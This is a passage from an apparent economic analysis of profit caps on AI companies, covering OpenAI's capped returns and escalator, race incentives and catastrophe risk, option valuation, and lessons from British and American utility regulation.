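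In that baseline, the prize makes up half of the industry's eventual value. Cutting the prize by two thirds, which reduces its share to a quarter, lowers research from 50 percent of the labs' computing power to 8.4 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 48.7 percent. If the prize grows to three quarters of the industry's value, research rises to 95 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. A strict cap on winnings at every lab could work like the smaller prize, provided the people in charge didn't value money above the cap.

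Gan also considers what one lab can do alone. A common rule chosen to maximize the labs' joint payoff would cut research to almost nothing and the risk to about 6 percent. If just one lab adopts that pace, its rivals slow from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. A single lab with a return cap would presumably slow down less, because it would still want to earn money up to its cap.

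These results come from an illustrative scenario that assumes a starting risk of 75 percent. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk instead, the contest for the prize explains on average 44 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule, rather than 65 percent, so a smaller prize would matter less.

### The cost of raising money under a cap

The main practical objection to a return cap is that investors will put their money elsewhere, so the capped lab will fall behind and uncapped rivals will build the most powerful systems. Altman made a version of this argument in court, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's estimates of the money it needed had grown. In 2019, it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. In a May 2025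 letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions.

Investors pushed OpenAI to restructure. The company's lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that SoftBank and Thrive Capital had made the restructuring a condition of their investments, JBizNews reported. CNBC reported in 2025 that SoftBank's contribution would fall from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of that year.

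As with the 2024 round, the cap was only part of what investors wanted changed, and some disliked the nonprofit's control at least as much after the board briefly fired Altman in 2023. The cap also hadn't kept OpenAI from raising money. Microsoft invested $13 billion on capped terms, and the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 was then the largest in venture capital history (Fortune, 2024). Hu and Cai of Reuters reported strong demand for that round, although those investors expected the cap to go. In August 2025, after OpenAI had said it would drop the cap, investors offered five times as much as it was seeking in a new round (Fortune, 2025). That fits the objection, but OpenAI's business was also growing fast, and there is no equivalent round with a cap to compare it with.

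A better place in the payout order can make up for a cap on an investor's returns. Suppose an investor puts $10 billion into a company that has a 10 percent chance of paying out $2 trillion, a 40 percent chance of paying out $50 billion, and otherwise pays nothing. Ordinary shares amounting to 10 percent of the company would return $22 billion on average. A claim capped at six times the investment but paid first would return $26 billion on average, because the investor would take the whole payout in the $50 billion case. The founders and employees would get nothing in that case.

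This only works if middling outcomes are likely. Without the $50 billion case, the company pays out either $2 trillion or nothing, so the ordinary shares are worth $20 billion on average and the capped claim is worth $6 billion. To match the shares, the cap would have to be $200 billion, which is exactly what the shares would pay in the $2 trillion case. Investors who expect only extreme success to pay will refuse any cap that takes a lot from them, unless they have other reasons to invest, as Microsoft did with Azure. The objection is most serious here because the same beliefs would let a cap change behavior.

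A cap can also backfire. *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* argues that the old structure made OpenAI much less attractive to investors, which meant giving away more of the company to people who wanted to maximize profit.

Defenders of the cap can reply that OpenAI doesn't have to win. Under its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, the mission comes before commercial goals and is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build AGI safely. Whether this answers the objection depends on what happens when a cautious lab falls behind. In his 2015 email, Altman assumed that who built AGI first mattered a great deal. But in Gan's model, a lab that nearly drops out of the race still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, mostly because it stops adding to the danger and partly because its rivals slow down. The model treats all labs as equally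 careful, though, so it can't capture the loss if the safest one drops out.

The other reply is to cap everyone, which would meet Altman's objection that a cap no longer made sense with many strong competitors. In the windfall model, more competitors make a shared pledge more attractive, because the race without one is more dangerous. But the model requires every competitor to sign the pledge and keep it. The safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, sets no penalties and leaves each company free to choose its own speed, as Gan points out. A common cap on profits would need much stronger commitments from them.

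## Caps that grow at a fixed rate

Even if every lab accepted a cap, it would restrain them only if someone expected profits to reach it, which was the third premise in the argument for caps. A company can reach a fixed cap by getting big enough, but it must also outgrow a cap that rises at a fixed rate. If the company's growth later slows, the rising cap can overtake it again.

### Catching a moving cap

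Let *V* be what the company is worth today and *K* the total of its capped claims. For now, treat the company's value as the amount it could pay out, which is only roughly true. If the company grows by a fraction *v* each year and the cap by a fraction *g*, then after *t* years the company is worth *V*(1 + *v*)^*t* and the cap stands at *K*(1 + *g*)^*t*. The two are equal when

*t* = ln(*K*/*V*) / ln((1 + *v*)/(1 + *g*))

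where ln is the natural logarithm. A company that starts below its cap reaches it only if *v* is larger than *g*. If the two rates are equal, the company stays the same proportion below the cap forever. A company that starts above its cap and grows more slowly gives two negative logarithms, and *t* is then the number of years until the cap overtakes it.

Growing slightly faster than the cap doesn't help much. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has $275 billion of capped claims:

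| Company's growth per year | Years to reach a fixed cap | Years to reach a cap growing 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 25 percent | 4.5 | 24.8 |
| 15 percent | 7.2 | never |

At 25 percent growth, the company would be worth about $25 trillion by the time it caught the cap.

OpenAI's valuation probably passed its caps during the last year that it had them. In the autumn of 2024 it was seeking a valuation of about $150 billion, well below the $275 billion of capped claims. By October 2025 its valuation had more than tripled to $500 billion, while one 20 percent increase could have raised the claims to $330 billion at most.

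### An illustration with OpenAI's figures

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that OpenAI had kept its caps. The example starts from OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) was still using in May. It assumes that the valuation grows 10 percent a year, that OpenAI pays out nothing along the way, and that it issues no new capped claims.

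The claims stood at $275 billion before the first increase in January 2025. The ruling in *Musk v. Altman* applies the 20 percent increase only to Microsoft's $60 billion claim from 2023, though other accounts apply it more widely. Two increases would have brought the total in 2026 to $396 billion if every claim grew, or about $301 billion if only the $60 billion claim did.

| Years after 2026 | Company's value | Residual if every claim grows | Residual if only the $60 billion claim grows |
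|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $852 billion | $456 billion | $551 billion |
| 3 | $1,134 billion | $450 billion | $770 billion |
| 6 | $1,509 billion | $327 billion | $1,036 billion |
| 9 | $2,009 billion | nothing | $1,348 billion |
| 19 | $5,211 billion | nothing | $2,235 billion |
| 26 | $10,154 billion | nothing | $49 billion |

If every claim grows, the residual disappears after about nine years. If only the one claim grows, the residual lasts about 26 years. Neither decline looks alarming at first, because in the first year the company gains $85 billion (10 percent of $852 billion) while the cap gains $79 billion (20 percent of $396 billion). In the narrow case, the residual grows for 19 years, and then the escalator eliminates more than $2 trillion in seven.

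A higher starting value delays this only a little. In November 2026 OpenAI reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, nearly 50% higher than in March. Using that figure in the illustration adds a little over four years to each case.

Faster growth makes far more difference. If OpenAI grew by 40 percent a year, the cap would never catch up with the company's value. After ten years the company would be worth about $24.6 trillion, and the nonprofit's residual would be 90 percent of that if every claim grew and 97 percent if only the $60 billion did. The best reply to critics of the escalator is that it would take very little from the charity if OpenAI succeeded on the enormous scale its founders had in mind.

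But no company grows by 40 percent a year for long. If OpenAI did so for five years and then slowed to 10 percent, the cap in the broad case would still overtake the company about 23 years after the start. The escalator raises the cap by 20 percent a year indefinitely, which would take it from $396 billion to $100 trillion in about 30 years, a little less than the world now produces in a year. The University of Michigan's $2 billion cap would have reached about $229 billion by January 2050 if the escalator had covered it.

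The illustration's 10 percent growth rate may be reasonable even for a leading AI company, because a valuation already includes the growth that investors expect. If a company pays nothing out, growth is their only return, so a fairly priced company grows in value on average at the rate its investors require. Investors usually require around 10 percent from large, established companies and more from young, risky ones, sometimes over 20 percent. A 20 percent escalator on every claim will therefore outpace a company's average growth once its investors require less than 20 percent. To keep ahead of the escalator after that, the company has to keep doing better than its investors expected.

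### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn now

OpenAI's revenue has recently grown far faster than 20 percent a year. It rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Quarterly revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), which cites press reports of what OpenAI told investors.

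The best comparison is Anthropic, which has no return cap. It has had to publish its accounts because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers common stock in a public benefit corporation, the form that OpenAI took in October 2025. Directors of such a corporation must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of other people. Most of the Anthropic figures below come from that filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so its figures come from documents and people that reporters consulted.

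| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | –109 percent | 15 percent |
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion | about $1.5 trillion at the offering price |

The revenue figures aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina notes. The margins are also "adjusted", which for Anthropic means leaving out share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations. Including those costs, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.

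Neither company earns anything close to OpenAI's old caps. Anthropic's adjusted margin implies a profit of about $2.5 billion in the quarter, or $10 billion a year. At that rate it would need 27 years to earn $275 billion, though the rate should change quickly because its revenue grew by 47 percent in a single quarter. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on the same adjusted basis. For 2025, TechSpot gives OpenAI's loss as $21 billion, which equals its spending of $34 billion less revenue of $13 billion. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports from audited documents a loss of about $38.5 billion, which presumably includes non-operating costs.

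Forecasts suggest that OpenAI's payouts are years away. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects to use about $278 billion more cash than it brings in from 2026 through 2030, which happens to be almost exactly the sum of its old caps. EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027*, gives projections, which it calls unverified, that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If both sets of figures are right, the burn will rise to an average of about $64 billion a year from 2028 through 2030.

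A company with those finances has little to distribute before 2031. By January 2031, seven increases would have raised OpenAI's $275 billion of claims to $985 billion if every claim grew, or to $430 billion if only the $60 billion did. Investors deciding today how much risk to accept would care about the cap in force when they expect to be paid. In the earlier example of a safe plan yielding $300 billion and a gamble on $1,000 billion, holders capped at $985 billion would choose almost as uncapped owners would. A cap can therefore stop influencing decisions years before it rises high enough to remove the restraint.

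### Why a valuation is a poor stand-in for a payout

All these comparisons use a company's valuation, but a cap limits what the company distributes. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it can change very quickly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO*). The next day they opened at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They ended that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

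The offering price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and therefore about 18 billion shares. At that share count, the fall during the first day's trading was worth about $260 billion, nearly as much as all of OpenAI's starting caps. Two weeks later the price had recovered to close at $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), which would value the company at about $2.2 trillion. Anthropic hadn't paid its shareholders anything in the meantime.

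Private valuations are no more certain. Deutscher (2026) described a completed deal in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, but EconoTimes was still calling $1.25 trillion a target in December.

A valuation also averages over very different outcomes. A company with a 10 percent chance of distributing $8.5 trillion and a 90 percent chance of distributing nothing would be worth about $850 billion before discounting for time and risk, but it would pay the nonprofit nothing nine times out of ten. The valuation includes the capital that investors have just added as well, and under OpenAI's old structure those investors would have had their own capped claims ahead of the nonprofit's residual.

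The company must also pay its suppliers and lenders before shareholders receive any money. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Those commitments may produce the profits that justify the valuation, but if the business does badly, they will absorb much of the cash that could have gone to shareholders.

Reported profit wouldn't be a better measure. ABC News reported that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that its cash flow over the same period was $3.9 billion positive. Most of the loss came from notes that convert into shares, which became more valuable as the company did. Accountants count that increase as a cost, so investors' growing optimism made Anthropic look far less profitable. The valuation, reported profit and cash flow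 differed widely as measures of how well the company was doing, and only the cash could have paid a capped claim.

### A cap that works like a preferred return

Investors in private equity funds often have a *preferred return*, a yearly rate that they must earn on their money before the fund's managers share in the profit. Rates of about 8 percent are common. OpenAI's escalator gave Microsoft something similar but much more generous. Its 20 percent rate applied to the $60 billion cap rather than the $10 billion Microsoft had invested, so the first increase alone added $12 billion.

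A cap that grows at a fixed rate behaves like a debt that gathers interest. If the 20 percent annual increase applied to the unpaid balance of every claim, OpenAI would have had to distribute more than $55 billion in the first year to keep the total from rising. If it applied only to the 2023 claim, OpenAI would have had to pay Microsoft $12 billion. Anthropic's current profit, on its adjusted measure, would not cover either amount.

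Holders also lose little by waiting when the cap grows, and may gain. Under the fixed $275 billion cap, a year's delay cost them $25 billion at a 10 percent discount rate. With a 20 percent escalator on every claim, they would receive $330 billion a year from now, which is worth $300 billion today, a gain of $25 billion from the delay.

One benefit of an escalating cap is that it removes the reason to hurry that a fixed cap gives investors, at least for those who are confident of being paid eventually. They still bear the risk that the company fails or a rival overtakes it in the meantime. Once the cap exceeds what the company can pay, further increases are worth nothing to them unless the company grows too.

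In the illustration where every claim grows, the nonprofit would get 54 percent of a payout made in 2026 and none of a payout made nine years later. Holders with influence over the timing would have reason to favor reinvesting profits over distributing them. Microsoft had such influence for a while, through its effective veto over major decisions in the 2019 partnership. Delay for this reason would be hard to detect, since fast-growing companies usually reinvest their profits anyway.

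### The residual as an option

The illustration uses a single growth rate, but nobody knows how fast an AI company will grow. Option pricing can account for this uncertainty. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a set price, the *strike price*, on a later date. Its owner gets whatever the asset is then worth above the strike price, and nothing if it is worth less. The nonprofit's residual pays out the same way, with the company as the asset and the cap as the strike price.

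Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the standard formula for the value of an option in 1973. If the company makes a single payout after *T* years, when the cap stands at *K*, the formula values the residual today at

*V* · N(*d*₁) – *K* · e^(–*rT*) · N(*d*₂)

where *d*₁ = [ln(*V*/*K*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ – *σ*√*T*. Here *r* is the interest rate, *σ* is the volatility (how widely the company's value swings in a year), and N(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

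This example uses OpenAI in October 2025, when it was worth $500 billion and claims on it would have totaled $330 billion if the first increase applied to all of them. It assumes 60 percent volatility, a 4 percent interest rate and a payout after ten years. The middle row starts from $287 billion, because only the $60 billion claim has grown.

| Design | Cap after ten years | Residual today | Capped claims today |
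|---|---|---|---|
| The cap stays fixed | $330 billion | $391 billion | $109 billion |
| Only the 2023 claim keeps growing | $661 billion | $339 billion | $161 billion |
| Every claim keeps growing | $2,043 billion | $236 billion | $264 billion |

An escalator on every claim moves $155 billion from the nonprofit to the holders and more than doubles the value of their claims.

Even so, the nonprofit keeps nearly half of the company's value under a cap that rises above $2 trillion, because volatility is high. In the last row, the formula gives the residual about a 7 percent chance of paying anything, but the average payment in those cases is about $5 trillion. With the fixed cap, the chance is about 30 percent. These probabilities are risk-adjusted and aren't forecasts.

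The nonprofit's residual is worth much less if the company's value is less volatile. At 30 percent volatility, it is worth $311 billion under the fixed cap and $54 billion if every claim grows. The escalator therefore removes 83 percent of its value, compared with 40 percent at the higher volatility. Whether a 20 percent escalator is tolerable depends on how likely one thinks extreme outcomes are. Someone who expects AI companies to become ordinary large businesses should conclude that the escalator gave away most of the residual's value.

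If the cap is fixed, delay slowly lowers the hurdle the nonprofit has to clear, because $330 billion due in ten years is worth $221 billion today at 4 percent interest. With the escalator, delay raises the hurdle, because the sum due in ten years is worth $1,370 billion today.

The dollar amounts are less reliable than the order of the rows. The formula assumes that investors can trade their stakes in the company freely, that its volatility never changes, and that the company pays out on one known date. It also assumes that the terms last ten years, but OpenAI's caps lasted less than seven.

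### The case for an escalator

Investors had reasonable grounds for wanting the cap to grow, the simplest being inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a fixed cap of $60 billion is worth about $45 billion in today's money after ten years and $33 billion after twenty. That gives investors a worse deal than the one they signed, but raising the cap by about 3 percent a year would prevent this.

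A fixed cap limits annual returns more the longer investors wait to be paid. A 6x cap limits them to about 20 percent a year if payment takes ten years, 9 percent if it takes twenty, and 6 percent if it takes thirty. These are maximum returns, and investors also face a serious chance of losing everything, so anyone who thought AGI was decades away would reasonably refuse a fixed 6x cap. They might ask for 50x instead, and the nonprofit would then lose heavily if profits arrived early. An escalator can avoid this by starting the cap low and raising it only if investors have to wait.

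Microsoft's 2023 terms included both a 6x cap and 20 percent annual growth in that cap, instead of trading one for the other. Either alone would have paid Microsoft for a ten-year wait, since $10 billion growing by 20 percent a year reaches $62 billion after ten years, about the same as a fixed 6x cap. With both, the cap on the 2023 investment would have been about $310 billion by January 2033, after nine increases. That is 31 times the money invested and allows a return of 41 percent a year. Part of the 6x was payment for the risk of failure, which was real in January 2023. But Microsoft had also accepted 6x in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the ruling mentions no escalator for that investment. Perhaps OpenAI had to offer more in 2023 because it needed five times as much money.

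The third argument is that an escalating cap protects investors who don't control when they are paid. A company usually decides when to distribute its profits, and OpenAI's investors answered to a board that a charity controlled. Under a fixed cap, that board could have delayed paying them for decades at no cost, in effect taking an interest-free loan. An escalating cap makes the company pay for delay, and investors without a vote have few other protections.

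A rate much lower than 20 percent is enough to provide this protection. Investors who discount the future at 10 percent a year lose nothing from a delay if their claim also grows by 10 percent a year. If it grows faster, they gain from the delay at the nonprofit's expense.

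## What a cap can be indexed to

Choosing a lower growth rate for the cap is hard because nobody drafting a contract knows what return investors will want in ten years. OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with this by picking a fixed rate of 20 percent, which would have applied regardless of prices or interest rates. *Indexation* instead ties the cap to an outside measure, such as consumer prices or the yield on government bonds, so the cap's growth rate changes with the measure.

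A cap that grows at a fixed rate can turn out worse than expected for either side, depending on inflation. British inflation reached 24 percent in 1975 and 18 percent in 1980. A cap growing by 20 percent a year would have lost purchasing power in 1975 and gained hardly any in 1980. With inflation at 2.5 percent, the same cap gains about 17 percent in purchasing power every year.

### Inflation minus X

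In 1982 the British government decided to privatize British Telecommunications (BT), the state telephone monopoly. BT would face little competition at first, so ministers needed a way to restrain its prices. Civil servants proposed limiting its rate of return, while the prime minister's economic adviser, Alan Walters, wanted a levy on its profits. The government asked Stephen Littlechild, an economist at the University of Birmingham, to judge between the two proposals, and he instead recommended a price cap indexed to inflation.

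Littlechild (1983), in *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability*, proposed a limit on BT's prices that became known as RPI – X. RPI is the retail price index, then Britain's usual measure of inflation, and X is a number the government sets in advance. If retail prices rise by 5 percent and X is 3, BT may raise the average price of a specified basket of services by 2 percent. If inflation is only 2 percent, BT must cut that average price by 1 percent. In either case, the basket's price falls by about 3 percent a year relative to other prices, or about 14 percent over five years.

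*Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (Littlechild, 2024) traces the idea of linking a price cap to inflation partly to the "Buzby Bond", a plan to let BT borrow from private investors while the state still owned it. BT would have had to keep its price rises at least two percentage points below inflation. Investors worried that ministers would hold BT's prices down for political reasons, and the link to inflation was meant to reassure them that prices could keep rising. An indexed return cap would similarly protect investors from inflation while limiting their returns.

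Littlechild expected the government and BT to agree on X within a few weeks, but it took about 15 months. The Treasury wanted 3 to 5 percent, and perhaps as much as 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1. They agreed on 3 only by extending the formula to long-distance calls. Regulators later reset X every few years.

He thought the choice of X was essentially political, because BT's share price would adjust to it. A higher X meant lower phone bills and less money for the Treasury from selling the shares, but the buyers would get a fair deal either way. The same applies to a return cap if the parties agree on its growth rate before investors buy in. A slower-growing cap makes the stake worth less, so investors will pay less for it or ask for a higher starting multiple.

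### Why the index must lie outside the company's control

Littlechild objected to regulating rates of return because it tends to make a company's permitted prices follow its own costs, so customers pay for any money it wastes. Under his formula, BT's costs had no effect on its permitted prices until the next review, and BT's own charges were only a small part of the retail price index.

British Gas, which the government privatized in 1986, had a more complicated formula, RPI – X + Y. X was 2, and Y passed the cost of buying gas on to customers. The World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* explains that gas made up nearly half of the company's costs and that its price was outside the company's control. The cost of gas then fell significantly, and customers benefited straight away. If Y had covered wages as well, British Gas would have had little reason to hold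 them down.

An index that a company can't control may still be a poor match for what it is supposed to track. A week after ministers announced the BT formula, the MP Tim Eggar warned in Parliament that it assumed BT was already reasonably efficient and that its equipment would not get much cheaper (Hansard, 1983). If equipment costs collapse while shop prices rise by 5 percent, a company that can raise its own prices by 2 percent will see its profits grow.

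The rapid fall in the cost of computing would be a serious problem for a price cap on an AI company, but it matters less for a return cap. A return cap rises to compensate investors for waiting, and the cost of waiting depends on inflation and interest rates, not on the price of chips.

### Choosing the measure

Britain has several measures of inflation, and the differences between them compound over time. The Retail Prices Index has usually risen about one percentage point a year faster than the newer consumer price measures, mostly because of how it averages price changes. A $60 billion cap that grows by 2.5 percent a year reaches $77 billion after ten years and $126 billion after thirty. At 3.5 percent, it reaches $85 billion and $168 billion.

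Anyone who can choose the measure later will be tempted to pick the one that suits them. *Is the end nigh for RPI* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes this danger as "choosing the inflation rate that gives the desired answer". It also reports that an official review called for Britain's statisticians to adopt a different headline measure, CPIH, which adds homeowners' housing costs to the consumer price index.

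Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has already switched from the RPI to CPIH when adjusting the regulated asset value on which owners of gas pipes and power lines earn a return. Some of these companies had issued debt linked to the RPI, so their debts and assets then followed different inflation measures. The RPI will switch to CPIH's method in February 2030.

Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025), which set the rules for 2026 to 2031, give gas networks an extra 0.03 percentage points on their cost of debt to cover the mismatch. One company argued that the allowance should assume 47 months of the old RPI, but Ofgem kept to 46. A return cap that might last for decades needs a clause specifying the index and what replaces it if the statisticians change it.

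Ofgem also indexes to interest rates. Its allowance for the cost of debt follows the average yield on two sets of corporate bonds over the previous 14 years, so a single bad month has little effect. The return that shareholders need is harder to index, because nobody publishes it. Regulators usually estimate it with the capital asset pricing model (CAPM):

required return = *R*f + *β* × (*R*m – *R*f)

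Here *R*f is the yield on safe government bonds, *R*m is the expected return on the stock market, and *β* (beta) measures how strongly the company's shares move with the market. Ofgem bases *R*f on 20-year inflation-linked government bonds, as Oxera notes. Since 2021 it has updated *R*f every year and kept its estimates of the other parts fixed between reviews. For the period that began in April 2026, it set the return on equity at 5.70 percent above inflation for electricity transmission and 6.12 percent for gas.

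Two contracts indexed to bond yields can behave very differently. Ofgem fixed the expected market return, so with a beta of 0.8, a one-point rise in bond yields raises the allowed return by only 0.2 points. If Ofgem had instead fixed the gap between the market return and the safe rate, the allowed return would rise by the full point.

An index can also count inflation twice. The interest on ordinary fixed-rate debt already includes the inflation that lenders expect. When Ofgem also raised the value of the assets funded by that debt in line with actual inflation, an unexpected jump in prices gave shareholders a windfall at customers' expense. Under the new rules, Ofgem allows networks the ordinary interest rate on this debt with no inflation adjustment.

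In one account of OpenAI's terms, Microsoft's cap would rise by 20 percent a year and also be adjusted for inflation. Those terms would have had a similar flaw, because anyone who agrees to 20 percent a year has presumably allowed for ordinary inflation already. With 2.5 percent inflation, the adjustment would take a $60 billion cap to $476 billion after ten years, instead of $372 billion.

### How American allowed returns drifted

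Most American states have no automatic index for utility shareholders' returns. A state commission sets the return on equity at a hearing called a rate case, and that return stays in force until the next case. These decisions form a four-decade record of what happens when people adjust a limit on returns by judgment.

*Regulated equity returns* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) studied 1,596 electricity rate cases from 1980 to 2018 and found that the average gap between the allowed return and the yield on ten-year US Treasury notes grew from 2.77 to 6.68 percentage points. The Treasury yield, which investors could earn safely, fell about 8.5 points over that time, from about 11.4 percent to 2.9 percent. Allowed returns must therefore have fallen only about 4.6 points, from roughly 14 percent to a little under 10.

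Rode and Fischbeck used the CAPM to check whether an increase in risk could justify the gap. Heavier borrowing makes shares riskier, but utilities' average debt fell from 1.74 times their equity in the early 1980s to 1.05 times in 2014–2018. The riskiness of the underlying businesses, estimated from the share prices of 15 large utilities, also declined. So did their estimate of the extra return that investors want for holding shares in general. In their regressions, commissions allowed a larger premium when each of these factors was lower, whereas the CAPM implies a smaller one.

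Rode and Fischbeck suggest that part of the explanation is the number 10. As the average allowed return approached 10 percent between 2010 and 2015, commissions' decisions clustered there, as if it were a floor. The number may have a similar appeal in Britain, where electricity networks told Ofgem that a return of around 9 to 10 percent before adjusting for inflation would be competitive. Ofgem replied that it doesn't target such a figure, according to Oxera (2025). Rode and Fischbeck are skeptical of another possible explanation, that utilities have captured their regulators.

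Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, added natural gas utilities and extended the data to 2022, for a total of about 3,500 decisions. They compared allowed returns with several estimates of what shareholders needed over the past three decades:

| Benchmark | How far allowed returns exceeded it |
|---|---|
| CAPM, central assumptions | 2 to 5 percentage points |
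| CAPM, assumptions closest to American regulators' own | 0.5 to 2 points |
| CAPM, assumptions giving the lowest required return | 3 to 5 points |
| Returns allowed in Britain | 0 to 4 points |
| A rule that passes on half of each change in Treasury yields | 0 to 1 point |

In 2025, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated that the excess cost American consumers an average of $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. The journal version, published in 2026, kept the $7 billion estimate.

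They also tested whether allowed returns respond faster when interest rates rise than when they fall. Using monthly data for each state, they estimated how a one-point change in Treasury yields affects allowed returns over the next six years. Allowed returns responded faster to increases than to decreases, though in the long run they moved by about half of either change. The asymmetry can't explain a permanent gap, because their model requires the two responses to converge. But yields fell for most of the four decades, and each slow adjustment gave shareholders a few more years of the older, higher return.

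The lag arises partly because utilities largely decide when to ask for a new rate case, and a utility with a generous allowed return has no reason to ask. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that each extra year between cases was associated with a gap 0.14 points larger.

The main objection is that shareholders' required return may not fall one for one with Treasury yields. If it falls by only half as much, as the last row of the table assumes, most of the excess disappears. But that benchmark is based on rules that regulators wrote, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis think those rules mostly formalize what commissions were already doing. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the commissions were right.

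The starting point also matters, because if commissions were underpaying shareholders in 1980, some of the later growth in the gap was a correction. The CAPM assumptions closest to American practice imply that allowed returns were far too low in the 1980s and 1990s. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find this implausible, because utilities kept investing heavily throughout.

Utilities may also have become riskier in ways that the studies can't detect. Their credit ratings have barely changed in 35 years, but ratings measure the risk to lenders, who get paid before shareholders. Betas are calculated from past share prices, so they could miss investors' fear of future events, such as a climate rule that forces a power plant to close early. Rode and Fischbeck accept that deregulation and policy uncertainty may have raised the return investors want, and they don't conclude that allowed returns are necessarily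 too high.

Some evidence from share prices is also disputed. If investors pay more than a dollar for each dollar of a utility's assets, its allowed return may be higher than they require, but Brattle (2017), another consultancy, rejects that inference. Commissions elsewhere may even have set returns too low. Rode and Fischbeck cite work on continental Europe, where courts have ruled that they did.

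Allowed returns in the United States were probably excessive, because they exceeded even the benchmark closest to regulators' own practice. The size of the excess is much less certain, and an estimate of 5 points depends heavily on the assumptions.

Rode and Fischbeck suggest that commissions commit in advance to a formula, such as the government bond yield plus a fixed margin. *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025), published by the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, also calls for a formula. Vermont, California and parts of Canada have used automatic adjustments, and Australia's energy regulator must follow a published method, as Frontier Economics' *AER releases expert report to shape 2026 rate of return review* explains.

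A formula stops utilities from choosing when their returns change, but it can still let the gap between allowed returns and Treasury yields widen. Vermont's rule moves the allowed return by half of any change in Treasury yields, so the gap grows when yields fall. Between 1980 and 2018, a rule like that would have widened the gap by about 4.3 points, slightly more than the actual increase of 3.9 points.

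### A $60 billion cap after ten years

Microsoft's claim from 2023 started at $60 billion. The table shows how large it would be after ten years under different indices. The growth rates are assumed round numbers, and the last column adjusts for 2.5 percent inflation.

| What the cap follows | Growth per year | Cap after ten years | In starting-year money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 percent | $60 billion | $47 billion |
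| Consumer prices | 2.5 percent | $77 billion | $60 billion |
| Government bond yield | 4.5 percent | $93 billion | $73 billion |
| World output | 5 percent | $98 billion | $76 billion |
| Bond yield plus 5.1 points | 9.6 percent | $150 billion | $117 billion |
| OpenAI's fixed escalator | 20 percent | $372 billion | $290 billion |

Indexing to consumer prices preserves the cap's real value but pays investors nothing for waiting. Indexing to the bond yield pays them what a safe borrower would. The 5.1 points in the fifth row are the average premium over Treasury yields that Rode and Fischbeck found for American utilities. Some economists consider that premium too generous, but adding it still produces a cap less than half the size of the one under OpenAI's escalator.

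Microsoft could fairly reply that OpenAI in 2023 was far riskier than a power company, but in this example the escalator is 15.5 percentage points above the bond yield, on top of the 6x starting multiple.

A bond index also adjusts to conditions nobody can predict. If AI greatly speeds up economic growth, interest rates will probably rise. At a 10 percent yield, the cap would reach $156 billion, and investors would be protected without having bargained for it in 2023. At 1 percent, roughly where ten-year Treasury yields stood in 2020, it would reach only $66 billion.

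American utilities gained whenever their allowed returns took years to follow a fall in interest rates, so the cap should adjust automatically in both directions. Averaging the yield over a year or more also helps, because a contract that used the yield on a single day would be a gamble for both sides. In Britain, allowed returns rose between Ofgem's draft decision in July 2025 and its final one in December, mainly because market rates had moved.

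### Tying the cap to the company's own value

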